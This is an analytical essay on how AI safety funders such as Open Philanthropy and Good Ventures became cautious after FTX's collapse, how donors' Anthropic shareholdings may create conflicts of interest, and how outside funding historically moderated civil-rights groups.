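Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building, at first for about a month. It had less money than a year earlier, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, and now had to consider many of FTX's former grantees as well. It therefore raised its standard for grants. The higher standard would have led to more rejections even without any concern about reputation.

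FTX's bankruptcy estate also tried to recover FTX's donations. According to *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, the estate had identified more than 1,200 charitable donations and had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. It pursued the largest donations first, but many groups that had received less than $50,000 also got letters. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* reports that Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism projects, paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that the estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety, to which FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million.

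In these cases donors harmed their grantees, whereas foundations usually worry about grantees harming them. The worst scandal in the field's history came from a donor whom many people in the field had admired, and it had nothing to do with protest.

*Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX* collects comments from early 2023 in which Karnofsky described the lessons he drew from the collapse. Before it, he had been moving towards less caution, partly because people at FTX seemed to be succeeding with that approach. Afterwards, he suggested that Open Philanthropy might do well to take fewer chances on people who could later prove to be bad actors, both in its grants and in its associations. Effective altruism was now controversial and in the public eye, so another scandal would do more damage than it would have a few years earlier. He nevertheless called this "only a fairly moderate update",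 and did not expect a dramatic visible change in Open Philanthropy's grants.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not expand into new causes in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation said it had stretched itself too thin and wanted to concentrate on strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. It took sole responsibility for the decision, said the cuts were not a judgement on the grantees' work, and acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

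Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it withdrew from. Commenters identified work on wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Parts of the rationality community, a network of people interested in careful reasoning who did much of the early thinking about AI risk, also lost support. None of the areas commenters identified was public campaigning about AI, so the withdrawals are at most indirect evidence about outside work.

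Moskovitz answered questions in the thread for hours. He later deleted his account, so his comments now appear without his name. Much of what he wrote matches the inequality. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning positive expected value. He had first tried to remove only the troublesome grants, but he couldn't predict which ones those would be when they were made, so he made broader cuts. He had also disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default.

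He objected, though, when readers reduced all this to public relations. Every unusual area also took energy and attention, which he called "more finite than capital". Insect welfare, for example, needed little money, but he had thought about it for a long time without becoming convinced that it should come before chickens, cows and pigs. He also felt responsible for what his money made possible, whether or not the press found out, and did not want to discover again that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

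The 5% figure probably understates the change, because it covers existing grants but not the proposals that staff would stop making. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote that his staff would now face a higher bar for anything likely to take up Good Ventures' limited time. A critic predicted that staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but said that whether the change was "huge" was a matter of judgement. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had created a chilling effect, but said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

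Good Ventures later loosened some of its restrictions. In October 2025 Berger reported that it was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

### Whether projects had to be obviously safe

The critic in that exchange was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum. He made his fullest case on a podcast, which *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) summarises. In his account, Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, a project had to be good and its reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

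Habryka argued that applicants learned to avoid saying controversial things without being told. Open Philanthropy couldn't announce such a rule, he said, because the announcement itself might embarrass Moskovitz. Instead, a group that said controversial things would get less money each time, or none, until it understood. He described his account as partly speculative, though he was quite confident of the broad trend.

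The explanation is plausible, since a grantmaker who can't discuss a doubtful case with the donor has good reason to drop it. But it is very difficult to prove, because applicants receive the same rejection letters whether the cause is an unspoken rule or an ordinary shortage of money. One reader attributed some of the refusals to limited staff, since Open Philanthropy's website listed only two grantmakers for technical AI safety, too few to fund many groups. Habryka also isn't a neutral witness, since Lightcone had lost its funding and he believes that Open Philanthropy does more harm than good overall. The podcast's hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

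Luke Muehlhauser had already answered similar criticisms in late 2024. He wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy refused particular groups were wrong, and that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders Open Philanthropy advised. Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental questions, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He thought its grantees criticised AI companies too rarely, and posted examples of staff and grantees who had done so. He later corrected the list because two of the writers on it worked for a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining examples are good evidence that grantees could attack AI companies, but they don't bear on Habryka's stronger claim that a group could lose its grant for attacking Moskovitz or Good Ventures.

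Habryka had claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to "several funders". When a reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures, he confirmed that Good Ventures had said some time earlier that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He didn't say which kinds. He called the boundaries fuzzy but far from Habryka's description, and added that Good Ventures paid for policy fellows who regularly worked with Republicans.

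This is the best evidence for Habryka's wider claim, because it establishes that the main donor restricted funding for one type of advocacy and that Open Philanthropy confirmed this in that discussion only after a reader pressed the point. The reader had argued that people choosing a career need to know what such an important funder won't support. Muehlhauser answered that the restriction should hardly affect anyone's plans, since other donors had money for such work. Good Ventures' July 2024 "exit grant" to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, fits the same pattern, though the timing alone doesn't prove the cause.

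Another critic said that, in their experience, Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk to policymakers in plain terms, usually because it thought the people involved were too inexperienced. The critic did not object to a funder trying to avoid giving offence, and accepted Open Philanthropy's decision to drop parts of the rationality community. The critic also acknowledged that few people understand both advanced AI and Washington, that the blocking had eased over time, and that some of it may have prevented harm. But the critic named no cases, so outsiders cannot judge whether the caution was wise.

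Good Ventures was not the only cautious donor. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka called the Survival and Flourishing Fund "risk averse" too, although he had helped build its grantmaking process and it had supported the Center for AI Policy when the other large funders would not.

### FTX and the other causes

The FTX collapse can't explain the whole change. By Habryka's dates, the shift came at least seven months later, and Good Ventures announced its withdrawals nineteen months after the collapse. Karnofsky had expected little visible change.

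In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and presented them as a billionaire's network in Washington. Open Philanthropy had also funded the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that many outsiders thought inconsistent with effective altruism, and Berger later regretted the grant.

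Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he was anxious about "potential retribution" for his national political work, which he said arguably had nothing to do with effective altruism. He also disliked the rationality community's willingness to include people with offensive views. Karnofsky's departure from Open Philanthropy's leadership may also have mattered, since one reader considered him its most politically skilled leader and thought it would have become more risk-averse without him.

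FTX did have a more lasting effect, separate from the scandal. While it was giving money away, Moskovitz believed the field was gaining other large funders. Once it failed, he was again by far the largest, and he wrote that he became "quite fixated" on the problem. In terms of the inequality, FTX's collapse raised L. If one donor pays for most of a field, anything that damages that donor's standing or willingness to give puts most of the field's work at risk. Most likely, FTX's collapse left Moskovitz exposed, and the events of 2023 and 2024 persuaded him to reduce the exposure.

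### Whether caution prevented attacks

In 2024, a reader pointed out that most of the bad press had been about work Good Ventures intended to keep funding, especially work on the risk of extinction from AI. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention, but wrote that he was aiming for less of it and that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations.

The attacks continued in 2023, when Politico targeted a donor-funded fellowship programme, a very clear example of inside work. In 2025, David Sacks drew on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's funding map to claim that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her funding total included money for research, so funders would hardly have reduced it by turning away a few protest groups.

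An attack in October 2026 relied on even looser connections. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student-run Stanford Review, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown of AI. Its main evidence included *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed in July. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organise the letter.

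Wang connected Guidelight to the funders mainly through its leaders' careers. One leader, Page Hedley, opened an account on an effective altruism forum in 2015 and spoke at a conference the next year. He later worked at Longview, which had once received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. He also advised a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Encode's connection to the Survival and Flourishing Fund was more direct, because the fund is one of Encode's listed supporters.

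These ties show that the people involved know one another and share some funders, but not that a donor planned the letter or paid the employees to sign it. Stricter screening of proposals could not have prevented such connections unless grantmakers refused to hire or fund anyone who had ever attended an effective altruism conference.

Caution may still have made the attacks weaker. If Coefficient Giving had paid directly for the letter, the Stanford Review could have reported that instead of tracing old jobs and conference talks. A politician who dislikes AI safety can dismiss a funder of research as misguided, but might call for an investigation of one that pays for blockades. Nobody can observe the attacks that a bolder funder would have faced, so the record since 2023 can't settle whether caution helped. It does show that a funder can't stay out of political fights by sticking to respectable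 work.

Funders also drew criticism for avoiding outside work. Transformer counted more than 500 words of criticism of Open Philanthropy in ControlAI's explanation of its strategy. In February 2025, a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference to insult the speaker and the audience.

### The Stop AI incident

Donors who fear protest groups got their strongest example in November 2025, when OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices because of threats from a person linked to Stop AI. According to Stop AI, a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group feared he might attack OpenAI's staff. It denounced his actions and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies.

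For a donor, this is close to the worst case that q × L describes. The harm could have included deaths as well as damage to the donor's reputation, and every group calling for tighter control of AI would have had to answer questions about it. The usual checks might not have revealed the danger, because an investigator can read a group's policies and talk to its leaders but can hardly predict what one of them will do after a crisis.

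The case also gives donors a reason to distinguish between protest groups. PauseAI says Stop AI exists because PauseAI's leaders would not let the people who later founded it organise illegal actions. After the incident, PauseAI US repeated its commitment to nonviolence and said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. A donor who required a written ban on law-breaking would have turned Stop AI down long before November 2025. Stop AI's members also seem to have intervened and raised the alarm, which is a reason to fund protest groups to train people to do the same.

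Such conditions reduce the risk without removing it. Transformer reported that PauseAI had organised a 2024 protest with the person Stop AI later accused. A donor to PauseAI would have faced awkward questions about that protest, even though PauseAI had kept its own rules. Professional organisations have similar trouble on a smaller scale. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired a podcast host as its director of public engagement, then quickly parted with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks.

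Three protest and campaign groups over two or three years are far too few to estimate how often such incidents happen. A cautious donor might treat the Stop AI case as proof that all protest is dangerous, while a bolder one might attribute it to one troubled person in a group that most donors would never have funded. The bolder donor's reading fits the known facts better, but a donor whose money supports most of the field has more to lose by being wrong.

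## Donors who own shares in AI companies

Donors can suffer damage to their reputations if a protest they fund goes wrong, and those who own shares in the targeted company can also lose money if the protest succeeds. Several of the largest AI safety donors own shares in AI companies or have given such shares to charities. Most of these shares are in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and went public in November 2026.

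### Who holds what

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and AI safety donors supplied some of its first money. Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round, which raised $124 million that May. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (since renamed Macroscopic Ventures), and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation Schmidt Sciences funds some safety research.

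Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake was worth billions by the time the company went public. The couple's spokesman declined to name the non-profit.

Bass (2026), in a post calling for a congressional investigation, claimed that the Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares, that their value grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that they make up most of the foundation's portfolio. The claim fits the couple's account of a transfer, but they haven't confirmed the recipient. If a private foundation does hold the shares, it has to list them in its public tax returns.

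Tallinn's stake appears to be his own. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reported that the stake had made him a billionaire.

| Holder | Shares | What the holder has done with them |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Anthropic, worth billions | Moved them to an unnamed non-profit |
| Tallinn | Anthropic, value undisclosed | Gives to AI safety from his own wealth |
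| Anthropic's seven founders | 1.69 billion in Anthropic | Pledged 80%, sold about 1.4% |
| Anthropic's staff | Many in Anthropic | Pledged about $23 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million in Anthropic | Has announced no timetable for giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI in October 2025 | Planned $1 billion of grants in 2026 |

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued it at $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing, and Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, noted that the timing and recipients remain open. Each founder also sold shares worth about $280 million in the IPO, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In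 $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). If all the founders gave away 80% of those proceeds, the total would be about $1.6 billion, not far below what the whole AI safety field expected to receive in 2026.

A charity could rely on gifts from a founder who has kept their promise and given away nearly all their shares, but who still helps run Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters to a separate company owned by the founders. A founder who keeps just 2% of their original shares still has a say in how that company votes. However, a trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors.

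The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint its directors. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the team responsible for the foundation's AI resilience grants. A successful campaign against OpenAI would shrink the foundation's endowment and challenge decisions made by directors it had appointed. The foundation can still do useful work on biosecurity or the safety of AI models, but it is unlikely to fund protests outside OpenAI's offices.

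### Friends and former colleagues

Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies began in 2017, when it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant came with no shares. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership through which it could influence OpenAI's approach to safety.

Open Philanthropy's public write-up of the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario later became Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela its president. Karnofsky married Daniela and, in 2025, joined Anthropic.

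Other staff have followed the same route. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was leaving after almost seven years to help design Claude's character. He had led the team that examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, including how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but said he was speaking only for himself.

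### What the flotation changed

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, and they began trading the next morning at $111.50. They closed at $81.91 on November 24. By December 4, according to Fortune, they had risen to about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120.

These swings matter to charities because most of the promised money is still in shares. *"Voluntary, revocable"* (Canelakes, 2026) describes a TechCrunch estimate that put Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion, based on a price of about $95 a share. The estimate includes the Public Benefit Fund, staff's pledged shares and the company's matching gifts, but not the founders' pledges. The same calculation gives a total of about $135 billion on November 24 and nearly $200 billion ten days later. The difference is more than 30 times what the AI safety field expected to receive in all of 2026.

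Anthropic's board may also give the Public Benefit Fund another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at $124.50 a share. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has discussed using it to help workers affected by AI or to give money directly to groups of people, but it has not committed to spending any particular portion on AI safety.

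Little of this money could reach charities before spring 2027. Most shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, until mid-May at the latest, and many staff cannot give away most of their shares before then either. Founders face limits of up to a year on some of their remaining shares. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some employees had sold part of their holdings privately before the flotation, so they already had cash.

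About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share-donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer staff. If an employee who qualifies for the higher match gives $1 million of shares to a charity, the charity receives $4 million. If the match doesn't cover gifts to a 501(c)(4) group, the same shares would provide only $1 million for unrestricted lobbying. The match would then favour charities far more strongly than tax law alone does.

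Alexander Berger told Smith that new fortunes from Anthropic and OpenAI could produce about $40 billion of American giving a year. He relied on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that donors would hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets when the two companies went public. Donors would give $37 billion a year if they spent 10% of that annually, or $18.5 billion if they spent 5%, which is about the minimum that private foundations generally have to spend. Donor-advised funds have no minimum.

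A small share of this money would greatly expand the field of AI safety. Five per cent of $37 billion is $1.85 billion, almost exactly what the field expected to receive in 2026. But donors may have other interests, and at least one Anthropic founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Berger said that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because the donors were individuals.

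Coefficient could still receive a lot of money. Smith described it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, although Berger said it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". An adviser that hopes to attract Anthropic's staff as donors has a reason to avoid offending them, even if it owns no shares itself, and might hesitate to fund a group that calls their work reckless. Expected donations have already affected Coefficient's grants in another area. In July, it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work in future.

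### Four reasons to go easy on a company

The simplest concern is personal gain. A donor who owns shares personally loses money if a campaign lowers the share price. This applies to Tallinn, to Anthropic's staff, and to its founders, whose unpledged 20% was worth about $28 billion at the offer price. Moskovitz and Tuna largely removed this motive when they gave up their shares.

Donors could still worry about the charity's future budget. If the shares lose value, the charity will have less to spend on malaria or AI safety, and a generous donor may care about this more than their own comfort. Selling the shares and buying a wide range of other investments would remove most of the worry.

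A grantmaker who owns no shares in AI companies may still feel loyal to people who work there. The grantmaker may find it hard to fund a protest outside the office where a spouse or former manager works, and may trust that person's private assurances more than a stranger's criticism.

Finally, donors may sincerely believe that a careful company makes AI safer. Anthropic says it wants to create a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. Donors who believed this in 2021 had a reason to invest in the company and to oppose campaigns that would weaken it. That belief could then explain both their shareholdings and their dislike of such campaigns, without the shares affecting their grants.

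### A campaign that costs a charity $500 million

Suppose a charity holds $10 billion of shares in one AI company and plans to sell them to fund work on making AI safer. A group asks it for $2 million to campaign for a rule that would lower the share price by 5%. If the campaign succeeds, the charity will have $500 million less to give away.

If the grant raises the campaign's chance of winning by two percentage points, the expected loss on the shares is $10 million, which brings the full cost of the $2 million grant to $12 million. A charity without the shares should make the grant if winning would do more good than $100 million of its usual grants ($2 million divided by 0.02). For the charity that owns the shares, the threshold is $600 million ($12 million divided by 0.02).

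| Rise in the chance of winning | Expected loss on the shares | Good required without the shares | Good required with the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $0.5 million | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2 points | $10 million | $100 million | $600 million |
| 10 points | $50 million | $20 million | $520 million |

Owning the shares adds $500 million to the good a win must do to justify a grant, whatever the grant's chance of making a difference. This matters little for a grant that is very unlikely to make a difference, but a grant that raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points must now meet a requirement 26 times as high. Donors' fear for their budgets should therefore discourage them most from funding campaigns that are likely to work.

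Even so, it is a weak reason to refuse an important campaign. A donor who thinks the rule would noticeably reduce the risk of human extinction should value it at far more than $600 million. A campaign for a minor concession might not be worth that much, but it probably wouldn't lower the share price by 5% either. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading without any new law. If shareholdings do make donors more cautious, the cause is more likely to be loyalty or an instinctive dislike of losses than this kind of calculation.

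Some AI safety advocacy can also benefit these donors financially. A donor with shares in Anthropic might lose nothing from a campaign against OpenAI, and could gain if customers switched to Anthropic. Licensing rules that large companies can easily afford might raise the value of those companies by keeping out smaller rivals. A halt to training would hurt all these companies. A shareholder considering only money should therefore prefer moderate regulation to a pause, and criticism of a rival to criticism of the company whose shares they hold.

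### Have the shares softened anyone?

Open Philanthropy preferred research to campaigns before its main donors owned shares in Anthropic. In 2020, a year before Anthropic existed, Luke Muehlhauser explained his doubts about advocating particular policies. The shares therefore can't have caused the preference, but they could have made it last longer, especially after 2023, when Muehlhauser had a list of policies he tentatively favoured.

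Tallinn is the best evidence that personal gain does not strongly influence what donors fund. He has one of the most valuable personal stakes of any AI safety donor, yet his money supported the Center for AI Policy, and his stated priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, which could reduce the value of his shares. But he is one donor, and someone with less money or weaker convictions might behave differently.

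Moskovitz has criticised the company too. On the day of the flotation, The New York Times published his statement that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He said that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety. The timing was awkward for an early investor and former board observer, so the statement is harder to dismiss as politeness. But making a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than funding a group that tries to force the company to slow down.

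Muehlhauser's list of grantees and staff who had criticised AI companies is also useful, but it needs to be divided by company. Criticism of OpenAI or Meta is weak evidence about whether a grantee could safely criticise Anthropic. Better evidence would come from comparing a funder's decisions on similar proposals with different targets. If a funder repeatedly paid for campaigns against OpenAI and refused equally good ones against Anthropic, ordinary doubts about campaigning couldn't explain the difference. Outsiders can't make this comparison while funders keep their rejections private.

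Changes over time would also help. If Bass's figures are right, the stake grew about fifteenfold between early 2025 and mid-2026. Over that period, a donor worried about the budget should have become noticeably more reluctant to fund pressure on Anthropic. Many people in the field moved in the other direction. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco offices on the day of its flotation. They demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI, and a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September joined them. Steven Adler, a co-founder of the standards group Guidelight, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

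This split will make it easier to tell sincere belief from the other motives. Donors who supported Anthropic because they thought it was careful should become more willing to fund pressure on it if they lose that confidence. Moskovitz's statement suggests he has lost some of it. If donors lose confidence but their grants don't change, loyalty or fear for the budget will become a better explanation than sincere belief.

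Bass drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same shareholdings. He argued that donors use their Anthropic wealth to fund alarm about AI, and that the resulting regulation will help Anthropic. He also claimed that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, can't judge Anthropic independently because its funders depend on the company's success. The concern is reasonable, but the funders' financial ties to Anthropic don't show that METR changed a finding or that a donor asked it to. His theory also doesn't easily explain grants that support a halt to AI development, which would hurt Anthropic along with its competitors.

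Disclosure and recusal rules would settle some of these questions with less work than studying grants. Open Philanthropy's 2017 write-up named the personal relationships involved but did not explain how they had affected the decision. Little public information exists about how funders handle shares in AI companies. In an old forum discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager of a fund that supported AI safety researchers expected a more formal policy by the next round of grants. A useful rule today would require grantmakers to report their own and their partners' shares, and to leave decisions about a company's critics to someone without such ties. It would also have to cover the donor, who can refuse a grant even if every grantmaker has recused themselves.

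Gifts from Anthropic's staff may provide a better test of conflicts of interest after the spring, when employees can decide whether to fund people who want to stop their employer's work. In July, Fortune (2026) described dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI, at which organisers discussed factory farming with employees. One of the organisers also ran a public appeal that raised $2.3 million for farm animals. Gifts to this cause don't reveal much about conflicts of interest, because better conditions for farm animals cost an AI company nothing. Anthropic's own early gifts went to causes such as a food bank and research on jobs, and it has paid for advocacy of AI safeguards.

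### If AI shares fall

The number of large AI safety donors grew in 2026, but many of the new fortunes depend on the same few companies. A field with one donor whose investments are diversified could have a safer income than a field with five donors who all own AI shares. Breaking down the 2026 budget by donor therefore makes the field's funding look more secure than it is.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argued that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative of frontier AI valuations", so that groups that investigate AI companies will have more money when those companies do well. These groups' budgets could fall just as a struggling company cuts its own safety staff.

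In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude estimated 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Chen also suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to AI.

By a rough estimate, the field would lose about a third of its expected $1.85 billion if AI shares fell by 80%. This assumes that AI shares make up half of the wealth behind Coefficient's grants and Moskovitz's other giving, and all of the wealth behind Tallinn's and the OpenAI Foundation's, and that each donor would cut their giving in proportion to their losses. Coefficient would then give about $400 million less than it expected to give in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation $200 million less, with smaller cuts in dollar terms at the Survival and Flourishing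 Fund. The one-half figure for Moskovitz is a guess, and donors could soften the cuts by using savings or selling other assets. The estimate also leaves out Longview and other funders, whose donors may own AI shares too.

Something similar happened in 2022, when FTX collapsed and Meta's shares fell. FTX owned about 8% of Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Its bankruptcy estate sold about two-thirds of that stake in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest later that year for about $450 million. The money went towards repaying FTX's creditors, so the stake didn't protect the charities that had relied on FTX.

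One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less in that world. This makes sense if the crash happens because AI progress has stalled, since the field would then have more time and face less danger. But Chen also raised the possibility that the US government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Donors would then lose money while the rival continued to build more powerful systems. A price war between AI companies could also destroy their profits without slowing their research.

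Donors can prepare by selling some of their AI shares when the restrictions end, or by paying several years of a grant in advance. Selling would reduce their financial risk. It would also reduce their conflict of interest, since a later campaign against the company would cost their charities less.

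## How grants change the groups that receive them

Donors who dislike confrontation can refuse to fund it, and their money may also change the groups they do support. Channelling theory, from the sociology of social movements, holds that outside funding pushes a movement toward moderate, professional tactics, even if no donor intends to weaken it. Koubek (2018) distinguishes channelling from co-optation, in which activists give up their aims. A channelled group can keep its aims but write more reports and hold fewer marches.

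Money could have this effect in at least four ways.

| Pathway | What happens |
|---|---|
| Selection | Funders choose groups that were already moderate |
| Conversion | Groups drop confrontational tactics to win or keep grants |
| Professionalisation | Paid staff replace volunteers and bring their own habits |
| Founding | People start new moderate groups because funders will pay for them |

All four lead to a field with many policy institutes and few marches, but some are worse than others for people who want more protest. Converting a protest group into a moderate one leaves one fewer protest group, while selecting only moderate groups leaves protest groups about as poor as they would have been anyway.

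Donors' habits make them likely to select some kinds of groups over others. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) describes mainstream American foundations as preferring technical expertise and elite persuasion over mass engagement. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Leery of Supporting Grassroots Organizing Need to Rethink How They Evaluate* says many donors find movements messy because a movement's goals and coalitions can change quickly.

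Groups can professionalise without pressure from a donor. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, summarises Suzanne Staggenborg's research on American abortion-rights groups. She found that career activists introduced membership lists, voting rules and formal governance. These helped the groups survive bad years and work in coalitions, but the groups also moved toward more conventional tactics. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward had gone further in 1977, arguing that poor people win concessions through disruption and that organisations curb it. According to the slides, scholars mostly concluded after a long debate that organisations do curb disruption but sometimes help a movement win.

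### Who paid for civil rights

In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines published a study of the incomes of Black civil rights organisations between the early 1950s and 1970. The organisations ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the more militant Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. Haines found that the moderates' income rose as the movement became more radical. He concluded that the militants had made moderate groups more attractive to donors, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) report that other scholars also linked Black Power and the urban riots to higher funding for moderates.

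Many other things changed in America over those two decades, so rising incomes alone are weak evidence that militancy caused the increase. The choice of groups matters too, and a reviewer of Haines's later book complained in Southern Changes that Haines hadn't made clear how he chose which organisations to include.

In 1986, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper reports of protests and other events with figures on funding, and found that Black communities had mobilised before much outside money arrived. Donors mostly chose moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and their grants made those organisations more moderate still. But some donors gave to groups they knew were militant, apparently because they wanted to support them. The money also didn't seem to distract the movement from Black Power. Funding declined after 1973, when disruption had already subsided.

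These findings support a less suspicious account of foundations, in which they start funding a movement late, help it keep what it has won, and rarely cause its decline. Jenkins and Abigail Halcli reached a similar view in a study of grants from 1953 to 1990. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes them as calling foundation support "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism". The article also mentions some exceptions. In 1953 two foundations began to fund voter education in the Deep South through the Highlander Center, which later trained civil rights leaders. These grants came before the mass protests and helped prepare for them.

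Dobson (2014) also thought well of the few foundations that supported the movement's leading organisations, calling their money "modest but useful". He was writing for a committee that wanted modern foundations to learn from the example, so he had some reason to emphasise the successes.

Neither account fits every grant. Grants that arrive as protest fades could consolidate the movement's gains or hasten its decline, and annual funding totals look the same in both cases. Letters between a funder and a grantee can reveal more about which is happening.

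### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Francis used such letters to argue that a funder had captured the agenda of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), whose main concern in its early decades was lynching and mob violence. Francis read the minutes of its board meetings from 1911 to 1940, about 11 sets a year, and counted mentions of racial violence, labour, education and voting. Racial violence was mentioned most every year until 1931. After that, mentions of education rose sharply.

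She attributes the change mainly to the Garland Fund, which a young heir, Charles Garland, had endowed with an inheritance he didn't want. Garland told its directors not to use the money to control any group's policy. At first the fund paid for work the NAACP had already chosen, including about $3,400 in 1922 and 1923 for its campaign for an anti-lynching bill. That campaign was outside work, with full-page newspaper advertisements that asked readers to contact their senators.

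In May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and began designing projects themselves. A committee proposed that the NAACP run a campaign of lawsuits costing about $300,000, of which $10,000 would go to fighting lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The committee later cut the plan to $100,000 and dropped lynching from its targets. One director, Morris Ernst, asked Walter White of the NAACP for cost estimates. White was slow to send them, then asked Ernst to say exactly what he wanted and promised, "I will give you what you want." When White sent a draft, he said he had "no pride of authorship".

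The directors approved the plan by six votes to five. The Depression then shrank the fund's assets, and, with only $10,000 available, the NAACP's lawyer concentrated on schools. His campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation.

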